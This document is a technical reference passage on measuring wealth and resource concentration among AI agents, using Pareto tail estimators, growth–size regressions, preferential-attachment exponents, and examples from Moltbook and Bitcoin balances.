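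Suppose the threshold is $100 and four agents above it hold $125, $160, $200 and $500. Their ratios to the threshold are 1.25, 1.6, 2 and 5. The logarithms of these ratios add up to 2.996, so α̂ is 4/2.996, or 1.34. If the largest agent had $5,000 instead of $500, α̂ would be 0.75. If the records omitted that agent, α̂ would be 2.16. Changing or omitting one agent's holdings can therefore move the estimate from below 1, where the largest agent dominates, to above 2, where the variance is finite.

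Researchers have often estimated the exponent by drawing a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line to it. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail index of 1.5. The Hill estimator gave 1.50, but the fitted line gave 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins that widened in proportion to x. Either of the line's estimates would wrongly suggest extreme concentration.

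### How many large holders it takes

With a known threshold and independent holders, the Hill estimate of the tail exponent α from k tail observations averages kα/(k − 1), which is too high and so understates concentration. For 20 tail observations and a true α of 1.5, the average estimate is 1.58. Replacing k with k − 1 in the numerator of the Hill formula removes this bias.

Scatter is a much larger problem. The standard error is about α̂/√k, which is 0.34 for an estimate of 1.5 from 20 holders. The 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 0.84 to 2.16, and an exact calculation gives 0.92 to 2.23. Either interval covers almost the whole range of interest, from tails so heavy that the largest holder's share barely shrinks as the group grows to tails light enough to have a finite variance. The AITRAP arena has only 22 agents, so its α would be about this uncertain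 even if every agent counted as a tail observation.

Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb, but this mainly limits bias. At k = 50 and α = 1.5, the bias is only 0.03, while the standard error is still 0.21.

Detecting a change is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose α really falls from 1.5 to 1.2 between two periods. If all holdings followed a Pareto distribution, the share of the top 1 per cent would more than double, from 22 to 46 per cent. A monitor that accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching this one, needs about

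k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5² + 1.2²) / (1.5 − 1.2)² ≈ 320

tail observations in each period. If the tail is the top tenth of holders, that means 3,200 agents. A fall from 1.5 to 1.4 would take about 3,300 tail observations per period.

The calculation treats the two periods as separate samples. Following the same agents through both periods would probably reduce the number, because an agent that is unusually large in the first tends to be large in the second, so part of the error cancels. The number would be higher if agents gain and lose together.

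### Ranks minus a half

Economists often estimate α from ranks instead. They sort the holders from largest to smallest, plot the logarithm of each holder's rank against the logarithm of its holdings, and fit a line. For a Pareto tail, the slope is −α.

Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009) show in *Rank-1/2* that this method has two easily fixed faults. In simulations with 50 tail observations and a true α of 1, the average estimate was 0.924, so the method overstated concentration. The regression also reported a standard error of 0.024, although the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.185. Regression software calculates the standard error as if the points scattered independently around the line. Ranked holdings don't, because sorting forces them into order, and this makes the estimate look much more precise than it is.

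Subtracting ½ from each rank before taking its logarithm corrects the bias, and α̂√(2/k) gives a more accurate standard error than the regression does. With both changes, the average estimate in the same test was 1.011, and the formula gave a standard error of 0.202, close to the actual 0.199.

The rank regression's standard error is √2 times the Hill estimator's, so detecting a given change takes twice as many holders, or about 640 per period for a fall in the tail exponent from 1.5 to 1.2. Gabaix and Ibragimov attribute the popularity of rank regressions to their simplicity and robustness. An analyst can also see from the plot whether the points bend away from a straight line.

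Dependence between observations can cause larger errors than either fault. Gabaix and Ibragimov also simulated series in which each value included 80 per cent of the previous one. For a true α of 1, the uncorrected regression on 50 observations then gave estimates that averaged 1.37, and their standard deviation rose to 0.52. Their example concerns values over time, but agents that run on the same model and make the same trades could cause a similar problem across holders, because 300 copies of one agent provide far less information than 300 independent agents.

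### Choosing where the tail begins

The calculations so far assume a known threshold, but in practice the analyst has to find it. Setting it too low includes ordinary holders that don't follow the Pareto pattern, while setting it too high discards scarce data.

For every candidate threshold, Clauset and colleagues estimate the exponent from the values above it, then measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves, called the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*. They keep the threshold that makes this distance smallest. They tested the method on a deliberately difficult distribution, in which the Pareto tail merged smoothly into an exponential curve below the threshold. The method needed about 1,000 or more tail observations to give good results, though it would need fewer if the break were clearer. Their simulations also suggest that setting the threshold slightly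 too high does less harm than setting it too low.

Searching for where the tail begins adds error that the formula α̂/√k leaves out. Clauset and colleagues applied their method to the sizes of email address books at a university. It placed 196 of the books in the tail and gave a tail index of 2.5. The formula gives a standard error of 0.18, but Clauset and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.6. The number of books in the tail was itself uncertain by 449, more than twice the estimate.

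A recommended way to estimate the uncertainty in the threshold and the exponent α is the *bootstrap*, which redraws the data with repeats allowed. Lei and Lei used it for AITRAP's Gini coefficient. The analyst re-estimates the threshold and exponent in each of perhaps 1,000 resamples and uses the spread of the results to estimate the error. This usually works reasonably well for α when the threshold is fixed and the tail has hundreds of observations, but it can fail in other situations.

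A bootstrap resample can't contain a holder larger than any in the data, and about 37 per cent of resamples leave out the largest holder observed. The bootstrap is therefore unreliable for estimating anything that depends heavily on the top holder, such as its share.

Resampling can also miss bias. If the threshold is too low, the tail includes ordinary holders, which makes the original estimate wrong. The resamples include the same ordinary holders, so their estimates cluster around the original one and are wrong by about the same amount. Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because repeated values create artificial steps in the curve and a small change in the data can make the best threshold jump.

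One alternative is to draw smaller subsamples and adjust for their size. Another is to simulate new large holders from the fitted Pareto curve, which allows for very large holders that are missing from the data but assumes that the curve is correct.

### Whether the tail is Pareto at all

The Hill formula produces a number for any list of holdings, including lists with no Pareto tail. Clauset and colleagues therefore add a test of fit:

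1. Fit the threshold and exponent, and record the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
2. Simulate data sets of the same size, drawing values above the threshold from the fitted curve and values below it from the real data.
3. Fit each simulated data set from scratch, including its threshold, and record its distance.
4. Calculate p, the fraction of simulated distances that are larger than the real one.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" rejects the Pareto tail if p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 simulations make p accurate to within 0.01. A high p is the good result here, unlike in most statistical tests, but it means little when data are scarce. In the paper's simulations with 100 observations or fewer, samples from exponential and lognormal distributions typically passed too.

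"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested whether 24 real data sets were consistent with a power law, and 17 passed. The net worth of the 400 richest Americans in 2003 failed, although its tail index of 1.3 was unremarkable. Bitcoin balances, which may be closer to what agents will hold, also fit a power law poorly.

A data set that passes may fit another curve just as well. The most important alternative is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithms of holdings follow a bell curve. Luck alone tends to produce this distribution, because many independent random steps add up on the logarithmic scale.

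Clauset and colleagues compare the two by calculating how probable each observed value is under the best-fitting Pareto and lognormal curves. For each value, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the Pareto probability to the lognormal one, then add up the results. A positive total favours the Pareto tail and a negative one the lognormal, unless the total is so close to zero that its sign could be due to chance. Across the 24 data sets, this test ruled out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads, which the Pareto tail had already failed to fit.

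Unlike a power law, a lognormal has no single tail exponent α. In a large sample from a lognormal whose natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the Hill estimator gives about 1.1 for the top 10 per cent of holders, 1.5 for the top 1 per cent and 1.8 for the top 0.1 per cent. If a monitor's threshold drifted upwards, the estimate would rise and concentration would appear to ease, although the holdings hadn't changed. Keeping the threshold at a fixed percentage of holders avoids this error, provided the records cover the same kinds of agents each time.

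### When the largest holders are missing

Large holders may be missing from the records for reasons related to their size. If the five largest of 100 tail holders are missing and the true α is 1.5, the Hill estimate will average about 1.77. Losing five holders at random would cause almost no bias.

Household surveys of wealth tend to understate concentration at the top because rich households are less likely to respond. Vermeulen, in a working paper for the European Central Bank, combined survey data with the Forbes list of billionaires and fitted a single Pareto tail to both. For surveys that made little or no special effort to include wealthy households, the combined estimates tended to show more concentration at the top than the surveys alone. In simulations, adding a few extreme observations to the survey data was enough to remove the bias.

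In *How Wealthy Are the Rich?*, Schulz and Milaković (2021) used a German survey and rich list to show that tiny changes in non-response rates could move the estimate of wealth in the tail from 1 to 9 trillion euros.

A goodness-of-fit test may not detect that large holders are missing from the records. Suppose the chance that a holder appears in the records halves with every tenfold increase in its holdings. The recorded holdings still follow a Pareto tail exactly, but with an index higher by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A true α of 1.5 appears as 1.8, and the implied share of the top 1 per cent falls from 22 to 13 per cent. More data of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

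For AI agents, the equivalent of a rich list might be a payment company's list of its largest agent accounts, or a cloud provider's list of the agents that rent the most compute. Such a list helps only if it is nearly complete above its cut-off and counts holdings in the same way as the other records. Rich lists of people often don't meet these conditions, and Tippet and Wildauer (2023), in *Finding fortunes*, point to their poor quality and patchy coverage. Their method uses no rich list and instead models how the chance of responding to a survey varies with wealth, but it still requires assumptions about the holders missing from the data.

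Adding a list of large holders partway through monitoring would lower the estimated α even if nobody's holdings had changed. A monitor should therefore recalculate α for the earlier period with an equivalent list, or leave the list out when comparing the two periods.

### Exponents from Moltbook

The agents on the forum Moltbook are one of the few large agent populations for which researchers have published tail exponents. The data measure attention and activity rather than money, compute or account access.

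De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents from the platform's first eight months. They report α without defining it, but they fitted it with the powerlaw software package, which estimates the density exponent, so the tail indices should be one lower than the reported values. Price and colleagues, whose data cover only the first twelve days, give the slope of a cumulative plot, which corresponds directly to the tail index.

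| Quantity | Source | Published figure | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | De Marzo and colleagues | 2.22 | 1.22 |
| Posts per community | De Marzo and colleagues | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Subscribers per community | De Marzo and colleagues | 2.40 | 1.40 |
| Upvotes per account, above 1,000 | Price and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The conversion matters because a tail index of 1.54 would mean that the busiest community's share shrinks steadily as the number of communities grows. At the converted value of 0.54, one community could have around half of all posts, however many communities there were. A slope of 0.36 implies even greater concentration, but it describes only part of the curve.

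The first three figures count posts and communities, so they don't measure concentration among agents. They also depend on how the largest items are treated. De Marzo and colleagues leave out the five default communities that every new agent joins, because automatic membership makes them a poor guide to natural growth. That is sensible for their purpose, but anyone measuring concentration would want to include such large communities. De Marzo and colleagues also exclude posts that spam bots had flooded. These made up 0.8 per cent of posts but held about half of all stored comments.

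An early fit also may not last. During the launch, comments per post were consistent with a Pareto tail with an index of about 1.0, but a lognormal fitted better over the full eight months.

Two other studies count by agent. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes the number of followers per agent as a power law. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, report that the top 10 per cent of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. They use the density exponent but don't state its value in the text. If interactions followed an exact Pareto distribution and the top tenth of agents received half of them, the tail index would be about 1.4. This is a rough conversion of their result, not a measurement of the tail.

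### How quickly α responds

Even a perfect estimate of α might change too late to serve as a warning. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem for incomes in the United States, where the top 1 per cent's share has risen by at least five percentage points since the 1970s. It starts from the standard model, simple random growth, in which workers' incomes change by random percentages that don't depend on how much they earn. Workers retire at a constant rate, and new ones on starting pay replace them. This turnover stops inequality from growing forever, and incomes settle into a Pareto tail.

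The delay is easy to see in a simplified version of the model, where everyone's income grows at the same steady rate and only the date of retirement is random. The tail index α is then the retirement rate divided by the growth rate. In the paper's illustration, one worker in thirty retires each year and growth rises from about 1.3 to 2.2 per cent, so α should eventually fall from 2.6 to 1.5.

Workers who started before the change all receive the same extra growth. Their incomes rise relative to those of newcomers, who started after it, but the ratios among their own incomes and the tail index in their part of the distribution stay the same. The new index appears first among the newcomers, at the bottom, and spreads upwards as the older workers retire. After ten years, 72 per cent of workers are still from before the change, and all of them earn more than any newcomer. The new index takes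 about 138 years to reach the top 1 per cent, but the income share of the top 1 per cent rises fairly quickly because high earners' incomes have grown relative to those of newcomers.

Adding random gains and losses doesn't remove the delay. With realistic figures for US incomes, half of the adjustment takes about 20 years for the distribution as a whole, about 40 for average income, and close to 100 for measures that give the most weight to the very top. Gabaix and colleagues also simulated an increase in the randomness of incomes from 1973 on, and the model produced a much smaller rise in inequality than actually occurred.

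They found two changes to the model that make inequality rise faster. In the first, which they call *type dependence*, some people's incomes grow much faster than others' for a while, whatever their income level. The model reproduced the rapid rise in US inequality when the fast group's average growth was raised by eight percentage points and people stayed in that group for six years on average. Among AI agents, the equivalent is a difference in growth rates that needs to persist for only a few years.

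The second change, *scale dependence*, is a form of size advantage. Suppose a new technology multiplies the log of everyone's income, measured in dollars, by 1.25. An income of $10 rises to about $18, and an income of $1,000 rises to about $5,600. This immediately divides the tail index α by 1.25, so an α of 1.5 becomes 1.2. Gabaix and colleagues suggest that this could happen when new technology lets the most talented managers run larger firms.

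The delays could be far shorter for AI agents than for people, because in the model they depend on turnover and on how fast incomes change. If agents lasted three months on average instead of thirty years, and their gains and losses also sped up 120-fold, a delay of 100 years would become ten months. That could still be too long for an early warning, so a steady α is only weak evidence that concentration isn't rising, and a monitor should also watch top shares.

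A rapid fall in α would be more informative, since simple random growth is unlikely to produce one in a population whose distribution of holdings has already stabilized. It would suggest either that larger agents have a growth advantage or that some group of agents is growing fast, but it wouldn't show which. The monitor would first have to rule out a change in its records and the arrival of large new agents with company budgets.

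Luck alone can quickly lower the tail exponent α in a young population, and agent populations are young. Suppose all agents start with equal balances, and random gains and losses, unrelated to size or skill, change the natural logarithm of each balance with a standard deviation of 0.5 per period. The Hill estimate of α for the top 1 per cent would be about 2.9 after four periods and 1.5 after sixteen. The same fall would be much stronger evidence of a size advantage or of fast-growing agents if it came after years of steady turnover.

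## Whether larger holders grow faster

To find out whether larger agents grow faster, a monitor needs data on the same agents from at least two dates. Economists have studied this question for firms since the 1930s, and their test and its known errors also apply to agents.

### The growth–size slope

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. If *Gibrat's law* holds, a firm with ten workers has the same chance of growing by 10 per cent in a year as a firm with 10,000. Edwin Mansfield tested the law in 1962, as Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik recount in *Gibrat's Law*, partly by regressing the logarithm of each firm's size at the end of a period on the logarithm of its size at the start. For agents the equation is

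log(end balance) = a + β × log(starting balance) + random part.

The constant a is the growth all agents share, and the random part is each agent's luck. The *growth–size slope* β is 1 if growth rates don't depend on size. Larger agents grow faster and pull away if β is above 1, while smaller agents tend to catch up if it is below 1.

A slope slightly above 1 can mean that larger holders grow much faster. Suppose β is 1.05 and a typical agent with $100 grows by 10 per cent. An agent with $10,000 then typically grows by about 38 per cent, because its growth factor is 1.10 × 100^0.05, or about 1.38.

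A small group of agents gives a poor estimate of β. In the last period, the four invented agents from the start of this reference have a slope of 1.8 under luck, 1.8 under the size advantage and 1.5 under the lasting difference. The true slope under luck is 1, because the odds were the same at every balance, and the estimate from the previous period is 0. With more agents, the luck would average out, but the lasting difference would still look like a size effect because the better agents are already the larger ones.

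### Why inequality can widen when β is 1

If β is 1, nobody's size helps or hinders them, but inequality still grows. The log variance s² changes each period according to

s²(end) = β² × s²(start) + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the random part. At β = 1 the old variance carries over in full and each period adds σ² of new luck. Below 1, some of the old inequality fades each period, so s² settles at σ²/(1 − β²).

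The table shows the Gini index for agents that start with equal balances and then gain or lose at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms per period. It assumes that the logarithms are normally distributed.

| β | After 4 periods | After 16 periods | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.84 | approaches 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.97 | approaches 1 |

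After four periods, the three populations have almost the same Gini, although they are heading for very different outcomes. The Gini also rises in all three, including the one where smaller agents tend to catch up, so an estimate of β below 1 doesn't mean inequality is falling.

### What economists found for firms

Santarelli and colleagues reviewed about 60 studies and concluded that Gibrat's law is neither generally valid nor systematically wrong. It tends to hold for the largest firms and in some service industries. They cite three influential surveys, including Sutton's *Gibrat's Legacy* (1997), that judged the evidence to be against the law. When the law fails, smaller surviving firms usually grow faster than larger ones, which corresponds to a β below 1.

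Hall (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth*, followed publicly traded American manufacturers. She tested Gibrat's law, which holds that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, and weakly rejected it for the smaller firms but accepted it for the larger ones. The result fits the idea that being small limits a firm only up to some size, beyond which its growth rate no longer depends on size.

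These results are a weak guide to β for agents, because a firm that doubles in size has to hire and train people, while an agent may only need to rent another server. The firm studies are more useful for showing how an estimate of β can go wrong.

### Noise in the starting balances

An agent's balance on any one day is a noisy measure of what it usually holds, since its customers may have just paid or its cloud bill may be due tomorrow. Noise in the end balance only adds scatter, but noise in the starting balance pulls β towards 0, because agents that happen to hold more than usual on the first date look larger than they are and then seem to shrink.

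Suppose noise makes up 10 per cent of the measured variance of log starting balances. The regression estimates the slope, β, by dividing the covariance of log starting and log end balances by the variance of log starting balances. Temporary noise inflates the variance but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the estimate is 0.9 times the true slope. A true β of 1.05 comes out as about 0.945, which makes smaller agents appear to grow faster when larger ones actually do. Even 5 per cent noise would push the estimate below 1.

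There are several remedies:

- If the monitor knows the noise share, it can divide by the remaining share, and 0.945/0.9 gives back 1.05.
- It can average several readings of the starting balance. Four readings with unrelated noise reduce the noise share from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent, and the estimate rises to 1.02.
- It can use a still earlier balance as an *instrument*. The slope is then the covariance of the end balance with the earlier balance, divided by the covariance of the starting balance with the earlier balance, all in logarithms. Noise in the starting balance drops out unless it is related to the noise in the earlier one, as it would be if the same unpaid bill affected both.
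- It can compare dates further apart. Over five periods a β of 1.05 compounds to 1.28, and losing 10 per cent of that still leaves 1.15.

Hall found almost no measurement error in the employment figures of the firms she studied, and most of each year's change was permanent. The same is unlikely to hold for cash balances that agents draw down and refill within days.

### Failed agents and volatile ones

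A balance of zero has no logarithm, so the regression leaves out every agent that lost everything. If small agents fail more often, the small ones that remain are unusually lucky.

Suppose some agents have $100 and others have $10,000, and every agent is equally likely to double or halve its money. An agent with less than $60 can't pay for its server and shuts down. Half of the small agents reach $200 and the other half fall to $50 and shut down, while all the large ones survive. Among the survivors, β is 0.85, even though small and large agents had the same odds of doubling their money.

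Mansfield distinguished three versions of Gibrat's law. The first covers all firms and counts a failure as growth of −100 per cent, the second covers only survivors, and the third covers only firms above the smallest efficient size. Counting failures reverses the result in the example. The small agents then grow by 0 per cent on average and the large agents by 25 per cent, because only the small ones also lose their last $50. Being large protects an agent from closure, but a regression on survivors would miss this advantage.

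Whether a study includes firms that closed also affects the results for real firms. Evans studied surviving firms in 100 American manufacturing industries between 1976 and 1980 and found that growth fell with size in 89 of them. Acs and Audretsch used the same database and period but included firms that closed. They found no significant difference in average growth between size classes in 60 per cent of 408 industries. In a Spanish sample, Fariñas and Moreno found that small firms' higher failure rate roughly cancelled out the faster growth of the small firms that survived.

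Economists often correct for failures by first modelling each firm's chance of survival and then adjusting the growth regression. The correction is most reliable when the data include a variable that affects survival but not growth, such as the scheduled end of a pilot project. The correction made little difference in several of the firm studies, including Hall's, so missing failures don't fully explain why small firms seem to grow faster. For agents, the monitor also has to find out why an account vanished, because the agent may have moved to a new wallet rather than failed.

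Volatility causes a different error. Small agents probably grow more erratically than large ones, because a single customer makes up more of their income. Suppose small agents are equally likely to double or halve their money, and agents 100 times larger always gain 25 per cent. Both groups grow by 25 per cent on average. But the average change in the logarithm of their money is zero for the small agents and 0.22 for the large ones, so the regression gives a β of 1.05.

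This slope correctly shows that the typical small agent falls behind, but it is wrong for the total, because the money held by small agents as a group grows just as fast as the money held by large ones. A monitor interested in the total can fit the average end balance in dollars, instead of the average logarithm, as a power of the starting balance. This also keeps failed agents in the data, with an end balance of zero. Unequal volatility also makes the usual standard errors unreliable, so the monitor should use ones that allow for it.

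### Age and top-ups

Young firms tend to grow faster than old ones of the same size, as Evans found in 76 per cent of his industries. Young firms are also usually smaller, so if a regression leaves out age, some of the growth due to youth appears to be due to small size, which lowers β. Adding age to the regression or comparing agents launched in the same month corrects for this. For agents, the age of the underlying model may matter as much as the age of the account.

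Money added by owners can distort β in either direction, even when no agent has earned anything. If every owner adds $100 to an agent's account and nothing else happens, a balance of $100 doubles while a balance of $10,000 grows by 1 per cent, and the slope is 0.85. If owners instead double the budgets of their largest agents and leave small ones alone, the slope is 1.15.

Subtracting top-ups from the end balance and adding back withdrawals removes most of the error, but money that arrives halfway through a period can earn a return before the period ends. Investment funds deal with this by calculating growth separately between deposits and multiplying the growth factors. If an agent's balance grows from $100 to $110, the owner adds $890, and the balance then grows from $1,000 to $1,100, the agent has grown by 10 per cent twice, or 21 per cent in all, even though its final balance is eleven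 times its starting balance.

Studies of firms make a similar distinction between organic growth and growth by acquisition, which Delmar, Davidsson and Gartner used to classify nearly 12,000 Swedish firms. A monitor should report both versions of β. If owners keep giving more to the agents that already have the most, agent-held resources are concentrating because of the owners' budgeting rather than the agents' earnings.

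### Who receives the next dollar

Payment records are more detailed than balances on two dates. For every dollar that arrives, they can show which agent received it and what every agent held at that moment. The *attachment exponent* γ summarizes the pattern. If agent i holds x_i, its chance of receiving the next dollar is

x_i^γ / (x_1^γ + x_2^γ + … + x_n^γ).

Network scientists call this process preferential attachment. They usually count links, such as citations or followers, instead of dollars, and they often write the exponent as α or β.

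The table compares an agent with $10,000 to an agent with $100. The last column applies to populations that keep growing and in which nobody loses what they have received.

| γ | Larger agent's chance of the next dollar | Larger agent's growth rate | Eventual distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 1/100 as fast | no advantage from size |
| 0.8 | 40 times as high | 0.4 times as fast | unequal, but lighter-tailed than a power law |
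| 1 | 100 times as high | the same | power law |
| 1.2 | 251 times as high | 2.5 times as fast | winner takes nearly all |

The expected gain of an agent with balance x is proportional to x^γ, so its expected growth rate (gain divided by balance) is proportional to x^(γ − 1). Agents with larger balances gain more whenever γ is above 0, but they grow faster only if γ is above 1. People use "the rich get richer" for both, so it is easy to mistake proportional growth for runaway concentration.

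When γ exceeds 1, a single random holder eventually dominates, according to *Sublinear multi-type preferential attachment* (2026). But *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (Kunegis, Blattner and Moser, 2013) cites earlier theoretical work showing that if γ is only moderately above 1, the distribution can first follow a power law for a long time. So a stable Pareto tail in a young population of agents doesn't rule out one agent eventually taking over.

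Kunegis and colleagues also measured the exponent in 47 online networks by relating the links each node received late in the network's history to those it already had. The exponent was above 1 in some kinds of network and below 1 in others, so there is no good reason to assume it is 1 for agents without measuring it.

For agents that spend nothing and grow slowly, γ and β are related by

β − 1 ≈ (average growth rate) × (γ − 1).

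If balances grow by 5 per cent a month and γ is 1.2, β is only about 1.01. A regression on monthly balances could easily miss such a small difference from 1, even though the same process would eventually give one agent almost everything. Payment records can show γ directly, so they are worth collecting.

### Estimating γ from payments

The *rank-function method* tests different values of γ to find the one that best fits the pattern of who receives new dollars. Suppose four agents hold $1, $2, $3 and $4. At γ = 1, they should receive 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of new dollars. The analyst orders the agents from smallest to largest along a scale from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch equal to its expected share, and marks where each payment falls. If γ is right, the marks spread evenly over the scale. If the $4 agent instead receives 60 per cent of new dollars, too many marks fall at the top, and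 a γ of about 2.6 is needed to match its share.

To pool payments from different dates, the analyst redraws the scale for each payment using the balances at that moment. The best γ gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the marks and an even spread. This distance alone doesn't give a margin of error for γ.

*PAFit* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2015) describes a likelihood method that estimates a separate attraction for each level of holdings, without assuming that attraction follows a power of holdings. Suppose 90 agents hold about $100 each and ten hold about $1,000 each, and the small holders receive 90 payments in total and the large holders 100. That is an average of one payment per small holder and ten per large holder, so the large holders are ten times as attractive, as expected if γ = 1.

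Over a longer period, the number of agents at each level changes. The method therefore divides the number of payments each level received by the number expected from how many agents were at that level and how attractive their rivals were. The rivals' attractiveness is also unknown, so the calculation starts with a guess and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

Pham and colleagues compared methods on a simulated network of 2,000 nodes whose true attraction curve was known. PAFit had an average relative error of 0.015. A popular older method, which uses payments from a single short window, had an error of 0.337 and gave an erratic curve. Mark Newman's method had an error of 0.168 because its estimates wrongly fell for the largest nodes. In a study of agents, that flaw would make it seem that size stops helping the largest holders grow, where concentration is most worrying. Pham and colleagues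 found the cause, and their correction reduced the error to 0.016.

*Choosing to grow a graph* (Overgoor, Benson and Ugander, 2018) treats each new link as a choice among the available recipients. It models that choice with the conditional logit, which economists also use to study how commuters choose between a bus and a car. A recipient's appeal is γ times the logarithm of its holdings, plus the effects of other features, such as its age. In a simulation with a true γ of 1, the method estimated γ at 0.987.

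The approach provides standard errors and lets the analyst test whether adding a feature improves the fit. For each payment, the analyst only needs to compare the chosen recipient with a random sample of the agents that weren't chosen, so the calculation stays manageable with millions of accounts. The analyst can also limit the options to plausible recipients, since a customer looking for a translator won't consider a trading agent. But the model takes each payment as given, so it doesn't explain who pays or how much.

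Ignoring age can make an estimate of γ fall below 1 when the true value is above 1. In *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks*, Csárdi, Strandburg and colleagues studied citations among 28,632 physics papers. The exponent was 0.85 without age and 1.14 once they allowed for older papers attracting fewer citations. For more than two million American patents, it rose from 0.79 to 1.2. Exponents above 1 didn't lead to a single winner, because ageing kept reducing the leaders' advantage. Agents may age in a similar way when newer models replace them. Ignoring lasting differences between holders makes the estimate too high instead. In simulations for *Spatial Dependence in Directed Preferential-Attachment Networks* (2026), a method that ignored them estimated a true exponent of 0.5 as about 0.85.

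An exponent near 1 also doesn't prove that payers care about size. In *Emergence of Global Preferential Attachment From Local Interaction*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2009) simulated networks in which people met mainly through existing contacts and nobody knew how many contacts anyone else had. The measured exponents were still between about 0.8 and 1.1, because well-connected people receive more introductions. Overgoor and colleagues simulated a network in which half of the links went to friends of friends and popularity had no direct effect. A model that left out the friend-of-friend effect wrongly attributed about 45 per cent of the links to popularity.

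γ could be high because agents win customers through referrals. The estimate would still be useful as a warning, since larger agents would be gaining more. But it would be a poor basis for choosing a remedy, because hiding agents' balances from customers would not stop the referrals.

### Estimating γ from one snapshot

Many data sets contain only final totals. *Nonparametric estimation of the preferential attachment function from one network snapshot* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2021) showed that final totals can still contain information about γ if the growth process was simple. Every agent that has received more than ten payments must once have had exactly ten. If few agents are at ten and many are above it, agents must move on from ten quickly. The attraction of a level is therefore roughly proportional to the number of agents above it divided by the number at it.

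Suppose 100 agents have received exactly ten payments and 500 have received more, while 12 have received exactly twenty and 120 have received more. The ratio of agents above each count to agents exactly at it is 5 at ten payments and 10 at twenty. Attraction doubles when the number of payments doubles, so γ is about 1.

The ratio is unreliable at the highest levels. No agent is above the largest one, so the largest agent's ratio is zero, as if it had no attraction. More generally, most of the highest levels are empty, and the analyst calculates the ratio only at levels that happen to contain an agent. Pham and colleagues correct for this by using simulations to estimate the probability that each level was occupied, then dividing the ratio by that probability. In a test with a true γ of 1, the estimate was 0.52 without the correction and 0.93 with it.

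They also tried the method on three real networks with known histories.

| Network | Full history | Snapshot, corrected | Snapshot, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Escort ratings | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| University forum messages | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The corrected estimates are reasonably close to those from the full history, but two are just above 1 where the full history gives a value below 1. They are too imprecise to determine whether larger holders grow faster. The correction also failed in simulations where attachment was weak and new members joined at an uneven rate, which is likely in a young agent market.

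In the example of the four agents, luck, a size advantage and a lasting difference ended in identical balances. The method can still estimate γ from a snapshot, but only because it assumes that holders differ only in what they have received and never lose any of it. It might therefore work for counts of customers or payments received, but not for balances that agents spend. Boughen, Lee and Palacios Ramirez (2025), in *A spliced preferential attachment model for degree distributions in networks*, offer another snapshot method with a more flexible attraction curve, but it also assumes that preferential attachment produced the data. Overgoor and colleagues advise against inferring how a network grew from its final distribution.

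### Bitcoin balances

Bitcoin's public ledger lists every payment, so it is one of the few places where researchers can measure γ for money. Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues downloaded the ledger in May 2013 for *Do the rich get richer?* (2014). It contained 17 million transactions among 13,086,528 addresses, about one million of which still held bitcoins. An address is roughly like an account number, and one user can have any number of them.

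The balances were extremely unequal, with a Gini index that rose early and then stayed near 0.985 from about mid-2011. Kondor and colleagues fitted a power law to balances above about 50 bitcoins and got a density exponent of 1.984, or a tail index α of about 0.98. This would imply an infinite mean, but the fit was poor, covering only the largest balances and failing for most of the distribution. A *stretched exponential*, which has a lighter tail than a power law, fitted the whole range better.

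They then used the rank-function method to study how addresses attracted payments. For links from new payers, γ was about 1, so an address with twice as many previous payers was about twice as likely to attract another. For money, they treated each bitcoin unit received as a separate event and compared it with the recipient's balance. No single value of γ fitted well, but values around 0.8 came closest. This is consistent with the balances, which followed a stretched exponential, the distribution expected when γ is below 1. But units that arrive in the same payment aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the number of events suggests.

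Kondor and colleagues also compared balances at the start and end of each month. Among addresses whose balance rose, the typical gain was proportional to the starting balance to the power 0.857. Larger balances therefore gained more bitcoins but grew more slowly in percentage terms. The researchers describe this as the rich getting richer, which is correct for the number of bitcoins gained. If an address with 10 bitcoins gained 1, or 10 per cent, an address with 1,000 would have gained about 52 (100^0.857), or 5.2 per cent.

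The Gini coefficient was close to its maximum even though the measured gains were slightly less than proportional to size. Extreme inequality can evidently persist without larger holders growing faster.

The monthly result leaves out addresses whose balance fell or stayed the same, which could change the conclusion. Suppose large addresses gain every month and small ones gain only one month in ten. An address with 100 times the balance of a small one would then gain 520 times as much on average over all months, so larger addresses would grow faster. The rank-function estimate avoids this problem because it includes addresses that receive nothing. It is also below 1, which makes the monthly result more credible.

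Neither estimate accounts for spending. If the address with 10 bitcoins gains 1 and spends 0.8, it grows by 2 per cent. If the address with 1,000 gains 52 and spends 20, it grows by 3.2 per cent. The larger address then grows faster, even though it gains less relative to its balance. Kondor and colleagues also looked at falling balances and found that many addresses lost everything within a month. Much of this was probably not spending, since users often move their remaining bitcoins to a new address for privacy. A monitor of AI agents would need to separate such transfers from spending before it could estimate net growth.

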